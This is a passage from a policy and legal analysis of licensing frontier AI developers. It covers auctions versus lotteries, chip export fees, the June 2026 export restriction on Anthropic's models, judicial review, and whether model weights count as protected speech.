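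Trading could correct a bad first allocation. Suppose a lottery had given both permits to A. B and C could together offer A up to $320 million, which is more than A's run is worth to A. This is a small example of Coase's argument. But A would have to sell both permits at the same time. If it sold one to B first, it would be left with a permit it could not use, and C could offer very little for it. With dozens of developers and changing multipliers, such deals would be harder to arrange.

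### Car licences in Beijing and Shanghai

Beijing and Shanghai, China's two largest cities, both limit the number of new car licences to reduce traffic and pollution. Since 2011 Beijing has allocated the licences by lottery, and winners may not sell them. The chance of winning fell from one in ten in January 2011 to one in a hundred by the end of 2013. Shanghai auctions its licences every month, and in March 2013 the average bid was more than 92,000 yuan, enough to buy many models of small car.

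The economist Shanjun Li compared the two systems in the published version of *Better Lucky Than Rich* (2018). People in Beijing did not bid for licences, so he estimated what a licence was worth to them. He used surveys of car buyers' incomes and data on car sales in Beijing, Shanghai and two nearby cities without quotas, Tianjin and Nanjing. He assumed that sales in all four cities would have followed similar trends without limits on licences. He then calculated who would have won an auction in Beijing.

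An auction gives car licences to the people who will pay most, but those people also tend to drive more and buy cars that use more fuel, which imposes larger costs on others. If these costs rise steeply enough with the value of a licence to the bidder, the highest bidders may be the worst people to license, and a lottery can do better.

In Beijing they did not rise that steeply. The draft of Li's study found that in 2012 the lottery produced about 7 billion yuan less harm from congestion, pollution and other effects of driving than an auction would have. But the lottery also lost nearly 43 billion yuan because many licences went to people who valued them less than the losers did. The net loss was nearly 36 billion yuan, which Li put at 30 billion yuan, or nearly $5 billion, in the published version. An auction would also have raised nearly 20 billion yuan, enough to cover all the city's subsidies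 for public transport.

Later research supports the direction of this result but not its exact size. *The Welfare Cost of Beijing's Lottery Policy* used a survey of what people would pay to estimate the net gain from an auction at about 20 billion yuan. Liu, Li and Shen found that the lottery made households enter at least four years before they would have bought a car if there had been no quota, because they expected to lose many times. This early entry accounted for more than half the loss. A regular draw for AI licences could also attract developers that were not yet ready to train a frontier model.

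According to VoxChina, people traded many licence plates illegally despite Beijing's ban on resale, but the cost and trouble of arranging these deals used up most of the gains. The same article reports survey evidence that citizens disapprove of auctions, so an auction can be more efficient but less popular.

The result for cars does not show that an auction would be better for AI, because a frontier model could do much more harm relative to its private value. Return to the case in which A, B and C each need one permit, and suppose that the expected harm to the public is $250 million from A's run, $50 million from B's and $10 million from C's:

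| Developer | Private value | Expected harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 million | $250 million | $50 million |
| B | $200 million | $50 million | $150 million |
| C | $120 million | $10 million | $110 million |

An ordinary auction would choose A and B, with a net benefit of $200 million. A fair draw for the two permits would average about $207 million, and the best choice, B and C, would produce $260 million. These figures are invented, but they show why the regulator has to put a price on risk before it can rely on bids. If it cannot estimate the harm even roughly, it has little reason to assume that the highest bidders are the best choice.

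### Objections to selling

The example illustrates the most serious objection, that a developer's willingness to pay does not measure its safety. A company may bid more because it plans to skip expensive precautions or release its model sooner. Supporters of auctions can answer that bidding starts only after a safety test, and that risk multipliers make dangerous runs more expensive. But both safeguards depend on the same imperfect tests as the other methods of allocation. An auction is safest when the remaining applicants pose similar risks and differ mainly in how much they would gain.

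The price might also affect safety after the auction if a company borrowed to pay it. If that company is close to bankruptcy, it may rush a model out to meet its debts, since its owners have little left to lose. Otherwise, in theory, the price should not change a company's precautions, because cutting the safety budget cannot recover money already spent on the licence.

Another objection is that rich companies will win. A large company can pay from its reserves, whereas a new one with an equally good project has to persuade investors. The large company may also bid to keep a competitor out. Suppose a newcomer would earn $200 million from a licence, but its entry would cost an established rival $250 million in lost profits. The rival would pay up to $250 million for the licence, even if it never used it.

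Governments can limit this. The FCC capped the amount of spectrum one company could hold in an area, and its requirement that licence holders build networks made unused licences risky to keep. It also offered small companies discounts on their bids. With a 25 per cent discount, a company that can afford $150 million can bid $200 million. But discounts encourage large companies to bid through small ones. In 2015 the FCC refused about $3.3 billion in discounts to two small companies because it concluded that Dish Network, a large satellite television company, controlled them.

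Trading compute permits can also raise risk, because the danger depends on who uses the compute and for what. If a careful developer sells its permits to a careless one, total risk rises even though total compute stays the same. This is less of a problem with carbon permits, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it.

The regulator could reduce this problem by separating the permit from the licence. Only licensed developers could buy permits, and the developer that trained a model would be responsible for it, even if another developer had first held the permits. The regulator would record each sale and apply the buyer's multiplier. For example, permits that let a developer with a multiplier of 0.8 perform 2 × 10^26 operations would let a buyer with a multiplier of 1.6 perform only 10^26. This system depends on records that identify the real user, and it would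 fail if a licensed company could rent its computers to an unlicensed one and report the work as its own.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the United States created a large quota for AI computing power without selling the quota or letting anyone trade it. The rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, required an export licence for advanced chips worldwide, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) described the rule as metered access to computing power.

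The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could get chips under an exception with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect refusal. Every other country had a cap of about 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, or roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. These countries could double their caps by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls.

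Approved companies had shares of their own:

- A cloud company from the United States or a close ally could build data centres in capped countries without using up those countries' quotas. It could place no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the United States and the close allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any one other country.
- A company based in a capped country could apply for a separate allowance, which rose over time to about 320,000 H100 chips in each country by the end of 2027.
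- A buyer of no more than about 1,700 H100 chips a year did not count towards the cap.

Within a country's cap, officials would normally approve applications until the quota ran out, and then refuse them. This was close to first come, first served. A university that applied in 2027 could have been refused because a cloud company had used up the country's quota two years earlier, perhaps for a less valuable project.

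If countries could have traded their quotas, one with unused quota could have sold it to another that had run out. The US government would also have learned from the price how much its limits cost. But trade could have defeated the purpose of the rule, since a country with poor security could have bought enough quota to build a very large data centre. The government cared where the chips went, so permits for different countries were not interchangeable. Instead of a price, the rule relied on negotiation and on companies' willingness to accept security conditions.

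The quotas were never tested in practice. Days before the 15 May 2025 compliance deadline, the government said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

### Legal limits on charging

An agency that wanted to auction AI licences in the United States would need permission from Congress, as the FCC did. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court read the general law on agency fees as allowing agencies to charge for a specific service but not to raise general revenue. If Congress clearly authorised an auction of licences for domestic training, it would not matter much whether a court called the price a fee or a tax, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax.

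Congress has less freedom with exports, because the Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The government may still charge exporters for services, but in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it was based on the cargo's value, which did not match the exporter's use of the harbour. Charging the winning price in an auction of chip export licences would probably be unconstitutional for the same reason, since the price would reflect the value of the sale and not the cost of examining the application. It is less clear whether a company that sells online access to a model exports an "article".

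The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is stricter, forbidding any fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering an export licence application. The Commerce Department therefore cannot charge applicants even the cost of hiring more examiners. Congress could repeal this ban by an ordinary law, unlike the constitutional one.

The Trump administration has nevertheless made companies pay for access to the Chinese market. In August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H20 chips to China if it gave the government 15 per cent of the revenue. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fortune (2025) that this was a tax, whatever the government called it. He also warned that changing export controls for money would put national security at risk. The Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Raises Concerns Over 15% China Sales Fee Lawsuit* reported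 that Nvidia had told investors such an arrangement could lead to lawsuits.

The government used a customs duty for the more powerful H200. The chips travel from the factory in Taiwan to the United States, where an independent laboratory tests them, and then to China. A presidential proclamation of 14 January 2026 put a 25 per cent duty on certain advanced chips entering the United States. The White House text exempts chips for American data centres, among other uses. Importers cannot reclaim the duty when they send the chips abroad, according to Livingston International's *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026).

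Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that both arrangements are unlawful. Dong works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a group that favours lawsuits on such questions. The article makes three main arguments:

- The payments are fees for export licences, which the 2018 Act forbids. Trump's own remarks presented the money as the price of his permission.
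- They are taxes that Congress did not authorise. The president based the 25 per cent duty on a trade law that lets him adjust imports to protect national security, but he exempted nearly all chips that stay in the United States.
- They may be taxes on exports, because they depend on the value of the chips and not on the cost of any government service.

The government could reply that the duty is not a licence fee, because customs officers collect it separately from the licence application. It could also ask judges to stay out of a decision about national security. The H20 chips went to China from Taiwan, so the ban on taxing exports from an American state may not have covered them.

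The customs duty makes it easier for the government to defend the payment against the fee ban, because the payment is no longer formally part of the licensing procedure. But it weakens the government's position on export taxes, since the H200 chips leave from the United States and enter it only because the government requires them to. The export-tax argument seems the strongest of Dong's arguments against the current arrangement, although the Supreme Court has not decided a case like it.

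The duty was still in force in November 2026, but on 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the chips to China and did not explain why. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), and each could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The Chinese government let in only a limited number. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If the duty applied to all of these sales, it would come to $600 million.

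News reports describe lawsuits against several other Trump tariffs, but none against the chip duty. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a law on economic emergencies does not allow the president to impose tariffs, as The Straits Times' *US small businesses file lawsuit challenging Trump's new 'forced labour' tariffs* reports. That ruling does not settle whether the chip duty is legal, because the duty was imposed under a different law.

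Nvidia has the most obvious claim, but it wanted the licences and needs the government's approval for future sales. Dong suggests that rival chipmakers, cloud companies, American customers facing higher prices, and states losing tax revenue could sue instead. They would have to show that the arrangement harms them, which will be harder while Nvidia is sending no chips to China.

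## Whether existing law lets a government license AI models

No federal law requires a licence to train or release an AI model in the United States. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department used its power to control exports to require a licence before foreign nationals could use two of Anthropic's models. The requirement lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful. Export law might support a similar order, but it gives no clear basis for licensing developers in general, let alone for limiting their number.

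### The executive order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company gave it first to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences before such tools spread. The White House was already considering whether to check powerful models before release. An early draft of an executive order would have made the checks mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A draft that President Trump rejected in May would have given the government 90 days to carry them out.

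Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. Under the final text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency uses secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could:

- ask the government whether a model they were building was covered;
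- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners;
- work with officials to choose those partners.

Section 3 of the order also states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. But section 5 leaves in place every power that agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department could therefore still use export controls, which it did ten days later.

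### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a public version with extra safeguards against hacking. Three days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to tell the company that it would need a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and could face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, unless they were permanent residents. It would last until the Commerce Department changed or withdrew it, as HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* explains.

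Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality. Within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not cover.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, in which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Bureau had regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular customers and often came before a public rule, but none had covered foreign nationals everywhere, as Lutnick's did.

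The government said Anthropic had kept a dangerous product on sale after a warning. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a company trusted by both sides had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

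Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and had exposed only a few minor software weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. A person close to the company said officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

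Neither side published its tests, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute. Both accounts could be partly true, since one tester might get only minor results from a flaw that a better hacker could use to get more dangerous ones. But the government never explained why it did not act against other models with similar abilities. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked about this on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem.

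Suspicion also grew because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, denied that the June letter was a response to a call from Amazon's chief executive. He told a House committee in July that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

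### From the letter to the unpublished framework

On 26 June, after two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick relaxed the restriction to let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. In return, or at least at the same time, Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the restrictions again. He lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

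OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 model to the public on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on social media. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

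The White House said at the start of August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it would not disclose the contents or say who had seen them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that the public did not even know which models it covered.

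In late September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised the White House that they would adopt strong internal controls and independent audits. The administration presented these commitments as self-regulation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The chip export rule of 19 November also deleted the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, as Holland & Knight notes. It gives the Bureau a further power to impose licence requirements on individual companies by letter. So by December 2026 the United States had no general licence requirement for AI models, but it could still restrict a single developer at short notice.

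### Whether this amounts to a licensing system

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it. Joining the framework is voluntary, but companies may feel pressure to join after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

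Kessler gave this argument some support. When asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew that the Bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

Officially, no developer has to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, also describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing. It warns that reviews could miss important models if major developers declined to join.

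From 12 to 30 June, the government imposed a licensing requirement in the strict sense, covering two models and their foreign users. GPT-5.6 never needed a licence. OpenAI could lawfully have refused the government's request to delay it, although it might then have received a letter like Anthropic's. If OpenAI agreed in order to avoid such a letter, the request had much the same effect as a licensing requirement. But this is one case, and it does not show how the government would treat a developer that refused.

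Developers cannot check their models against a standard they have not seen, so the arrangement shares one of the worst features of official selection. It also lets officials influence which customers get a model first. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that a government could use that power against companies it disliked. However, there is no sign that the arrangement limits the number of developers.

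### What counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers software and technology as well as goods. It treats the release of technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export, and the Bureau's regulations treat the person's home country as the destination. An engineer in California who shows a restricted chip design to a Chinese colleague may therefore have exported it to China.

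According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick relied on two main provisions. One is section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is section 744.22 of the Bureau's regulations, which covers exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

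Section 4817 expressly allows the department to impose an interim control by telling a person that a licence is required. But the section applies to technology that the government has identified through a process involving several departments and public comment. The four House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. Kessler later said that an "is informed" letter needs no review by other departments. That may be true of most such letters, but this one also relied on section 4817, which has its own procedure.

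Section 744.22 has a different weakness because it concerns a limited set of countries, while Lutnick restricted nationals of every country, including close allies. The section covers the risk that an item will be diverted, so he could argue that a user in France might pass access to a Chinese spy agency. But he did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

The hardest question is whether using a model on somebody else's computer is an export at all. The answer may depend on what the foreign person receives:

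| What the foreign person receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Probably, because the weights are the technology itself |
| An answer containing information needed to make or use a restricted item | Possibly, depending on the answer |
| Ordinary use of a model on the developer's servers | Doubtful, because the user never receives the model |

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, thought the government had a plausible case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) argued that a control on the weights would fit export law best. Such a control would not affect ordinary users, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, but it would affect foreign employees who work with the weights directly. That could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the flaw.

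Rozenshtein also saw an argument for controlling some of a model's answers. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If software for cyberattacks is controlled, an answer explaining how to develop it might be too. The government would then have to justify blocking every answer to prevent a few dangerous ones. It could do so only if Anthropic's filters did not work, and whether they worked was in dispute.

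The Harvard essay is more sceptical. When the Bureau revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that a person releases technology only by revealing it, and that theoretical or potential access is not enough. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees the answer but not the weights, the design or the source code. The essay concludes that calling this a release is "a considerable stretch".

The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train its own. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the essay cites a similar case in the existing rules. Object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, is not subject to the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard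 to see why the possibility of distillation should make letting someone use a model a release, when the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make sharing object code a release.

The two views partly agree, because Rozenshtein also doubted that remote use is an export. He wrote on 15 June, before the press published the letter. The letter weakens his second argument, because in it Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any dangerous answers.

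Earlier official statements also count against the government. The Bureau had advised that renting out computing power is not an export, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale, a law firm that represents Anthropic in the supply-chain dispute, reads this support as a sign that the Bureau thought it needed new powers. But Congress can also pass a law simply to remove doubt, so this evidence is not decisive.

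Even if the government won all these arguments, export law would be a poor basis for a licensing system. It does not cover an American company that trains a model in the United States and offers it only to American citizens. It also generally excludes software that anyone may freely copy, so a developer could escape some controls by publishing a model's weights, which may be the most dangerous choice.

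### Other laws the government might use

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president restrict many dealings with foreign countries and their nationals during a declared emergency. The Treasury has used it to bar companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. But the Act protects the exchange of "informational materials" such as books and films, and an AI model's answers might qualify. The Act also would not support a licence for domestic training, because it covers foreign dealings.

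The Defense Production Act comes closer to capped licensing. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo the Institute for Law & AI wrote before Trump returned to office, suggests that the government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its licensing conditions, or order companies that didn't meet them to put other work first.

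The memo considers this unlikely. Presidents had not used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the government told companies to make masks and ventilators. Congress had also renewed the Act only until September 2025, so any later use would require another renewal. In short, the memo concludes that existing law could not support a full system for licensing hardware, training and release.

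### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic chose to negotiate over the June letter, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington on 23 June. Legion is a Californian company that makes software for lawyers. According to NDTV, the restriction had cut off Legion's software developers in Canada and disrupted its business. Legion asked the court to cancel the directive and said it would also seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement during the case.

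Legion argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and IEEPA and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were protected informational materials.

To sue in federal court, a company must have standing, which means showing that it suffered a real injury, that the defendant caused it, and that a court order would probably help. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was essential to its product, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Its claim was strongest for the Canadian staff, whom the letter directly affected. The government could have argued that the American staff lost access because Anthropic itself decided to close the models to everyone. Legion would have answered that Anthropic's decision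 was a predictable result of the letter, and the Supreme Court has accepted that kind of link as enough to show causation in other cases.

No judge ruled on these questions. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July that Legion withdrew its claims after the government lifted the restriction. A court can sometimes rule on a restriction that has ended if it was too short to challenge in time and the same company is likely to face it again. Legion did not pursue that argument, so the case sets no precedent for or against another letter.

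### Limits on judicial review

A court might not have examined the letter closely anyway. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the part that lets companies challenge agency decisions in court. A judge can normally review whether an agency explained its decision, considered the evidence and followed the required procedure, but a company disputing an export licensing decision usually cannot get that review. Legion's claim under the Administrative Procedure Act would have faced this obstacle immediately.

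In one of Anthropic's two lawsuits over its supply-chain dispute, the government had to submit the documents on which it had based its decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes that record as "slim". A company challenging an export letter would have no similar right to see the government's record and attack its gaps.

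Companies can still bring three kinds of claim. The first is that the government violated the Constitution. The Supreme Court ruled in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must speak very clearly to keep such claims out of court, and the 2018 Act does not mention them. A developer could argue that a licence requirement restricts speech, that officials punished it for its opinions, or that they denied it a fair procedure.

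The last argument succeeded in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). The president had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon, and the law barred courts from reviewing his decision. A federal appeals court still ruled that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. Ralls already owned the projects, so a developer already selling a model would have a better claim than one applying for its first licence.

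Second, a company can argue that an official acted completely outside the law. This is much harder than showing that the official probably misread a statute. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said a challenger must show that the agency went entirely beyond its powers and violated a specific prohibition. The Court added that such claims rarely succeed.

The appeals court in Washington has applied a similar test to the 2018 Act. The Commerce Department had put a Chinese textile maker, Changji Esquel, on a list of restricted companies because of alleged forced labour. The company argued that the Act did not allow restrictions for that reason. In 2022 the court refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown a clear enough violation.

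A challenge to the Anthropic letter would probably face the same problem. If lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether remote use is an export, the department's reading may be wrong without being completely outside the law. The government might therefore lose under ordinary review but win under this test. The claim that Lutnick skipped the procedure in section 4817 looks stronger, because it rests on a specific requirement. Even then, the government could rely on section 744.22 instead.

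Third, a company can defend itself if the government tries to punish it. The 2018 Act requires a hearing before the department imposes a civil penalty, and in a criminal case prosecutors would have to prove that the company had made an unlicensed export. But the company would have to disobey the letter first. Individuals who wilfully break the Act face up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would take that risk to test a legal theory.

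Courts are also cautious in national security cases. On 25 September 2026 the Washington appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic. It held that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary of War's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November. The ruling is only a rough guide to a case about export controls, because it concerns a different statute and what the military and its contractors may buy. The government has more freedom to choose its own suppliers than to decide what a company may sell to the public.

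### The major questions doctrine and Loper Bright

A government that wanted a permanent licensing system would also face the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political importance must show that Congress clearly gave it that power, and a vague or rarely used provision is not enough.

The Environmental Protection Agency relied on a little-used part of the Clean Air Act to move electricity generation from coal towards gas and renewable energy. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that such a major change needed "clear congressional authorization", which the agency could not show.

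A system for licensing companies to build frontier models would be an obvious candidate for the same treatment. Companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, Congress is still debating how to regulate it, and no existing statute mentions a licence to train a model. An agency would probably lose in court if it based such a system on a general power to promote security.

The June letter is a less certain case. Lutnick used an old kind of legal tool in a new way, which invites suspicion, but he restricted one company for less than three weeks. The 2018 Act also gives his department express power over emerging technology.

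The major questions doctrine may also be weaker in national security cases. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had never applied it to national security or foreign policy. The February 2026 ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs did not fully settle whether it applies there, because only three of the six justices in the majority relied partly on the doctrine. The other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation.

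The second rule, from *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), is that judges must decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. The case was about whether a federal agency could make herring boats pay for the observers who monitored their catch. From 1984 until the Supreme Court's decision in this case, judges had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even if they would have read it differently.

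Under the old approach, the Commerce Department could have argued that "export" was unclear and that its reading was reasonable. After *Loper Bright*, it would need to persuade a judge that remote use really is an export. But there are three reasons why the case may help an AI developer less than it seems:

- The Supreme Court based its ruling on the review section of the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not apply to decisions under the 2018 Act. Judges might follow the same reasoning anyway, but the ruling does not strictly require it.
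- Part of the dispute concerns the Bureau's own regulations. Courts can still sometimes defer to an agency's reading of an unclear regulation, though less readily if it contradicts what the agency said before, as it may here.
- Congress can still leave a choice to an agency. If a statute tells the Secretary to set "appropriate" conditions, a judge decides how far that power extends and then leaves the Secretary free to choose within it.

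### What a licensing statute would need to say

Congress could answer most of these objections by writing the powers into a statute. If a law told the Secretary of Commerce only to "ensure the safe development of artificial intelligence", the Secretary might use it to publish standards, but would struggle to defend a rule that allowed only five companies to train frontier models. A law providing that "the Secretary may issue no more than five licences at one time" would make it hard to argue that Congress had not authorised a cap.

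A statute for capped licences would need to settle at least five matters:

- **The activity.** It should state whether a company needs a licence to train a model, release it, publish its weights or let people use it remotely. A compute threshold could decide which models are covered, with a power to update it.
- **The cap.** It should fix the number of licences or the total compute, or let an agency fix them for stated reasons.
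- **Refusal.** It should state that the agency may refuse an applicant that has passed every safety test. Without this, the applicant could argue that passing entitles it to a licence.
- **The method.** It should authorise the contest, draw or auction that the agency will use. For an auction, that includes express power to raise money.
- **The procedure.** It should state whether losing applicants get a hearing, what reasons they receive and which court can review the decision.

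The statute should specify how the agency chooses licensees and what procedure it must follow, as American radio licensing shows. The FCC needed new laws before it could replace its hearings with lotteries and later with auctions. An AI agency that inherited a general duty to hold hearings could have to run long contests between applicants even if a lottery would be fairer.

The Constitution allows Congress to let an agency decide how many licences to issue, if the law gives the agency what the Supreme Court calls an "intelligible principle" to follow. The law could, for instance, tell the agency to issue as many licences as it can properly inspect each year and to publish its calculation. The agency could then raise the cap as it hired more examiners, without returning to Congress. Courts apply this requirement generously, so a limit based on "acceptable risk" would probably also pass. But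 that limit would be harder to defend in a particular case, because nobody can yet measure the risk well.

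## Whether an AI licence restrains speech

A statute can give an agency clear power to license AI models and still violate the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that forbid speech without an official's advance permission.

Whether an AI licence restrains speech affects what a rejected company has to prove. If the licence covers an ordinary business, the company generally has to show that the limit on licences has no rational basis. If the company needs the licence to speak, it can win by showing that the law gives officials too much discretion, even if they have treated it fairly. A court could then strike down the scheme because of the discretion that supporters of comparative selection value.

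### Source code and model weights

Source code, the version of a program that people write and read, has the best claim to protection. In the 1990s the government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student in California, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The licensing rules were therefore a prior restraint. They let officials refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might harm national security or foreign policy, set no firm deadline for a final decision and offered no meaningful review in court.

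The court withdrew that opinion later that year to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place, so *Bernstein* does not bind other judges. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course. In that case, another appeals court also ruled that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that the government could take account of what the code does when it runs.

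In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order was aimed at what the program did and not at any idea it expressed.

Model weights are harder to classify because nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model but not the weights. Engineers write and discuss the algorithms in ordinary programming languages, but nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one, and the weights give instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher compare the weights to object code, which *Bernstein* did not protect.

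They also compare a model to a skyscraper, whose lift shafts are not speech even though architects communicate through building plans. They concede that the comparison is imperfect, because a language model, unlike a lift shaft, produces language.

The law professor Jane Bambauer took a broader view in *Is Data Speech?* (2014), arguing that data deserves protection because people learn from it, whether or not its author meant to express an opinion. The Supreme Court had already described creating and sharing information as speech in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Bambauer was writing about privacy laws, but her reasoning would also cover publishing model weights, because researchers study published weights to find out how models work.

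The two views may lead to similar results when a model is dangerous. Even if weights are speech, *Corley* suggests that the government can still regulate what they do. The rule would have to pass intermediate scrutiny, meaning that it must serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and not restrict much more speech than necessary. The government's burden would be moderate for a safety test but heavier for a cap on licences, because it would have to explain why it restricted the speech of a developer that had passed the test.

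### Outputs and the rights of users

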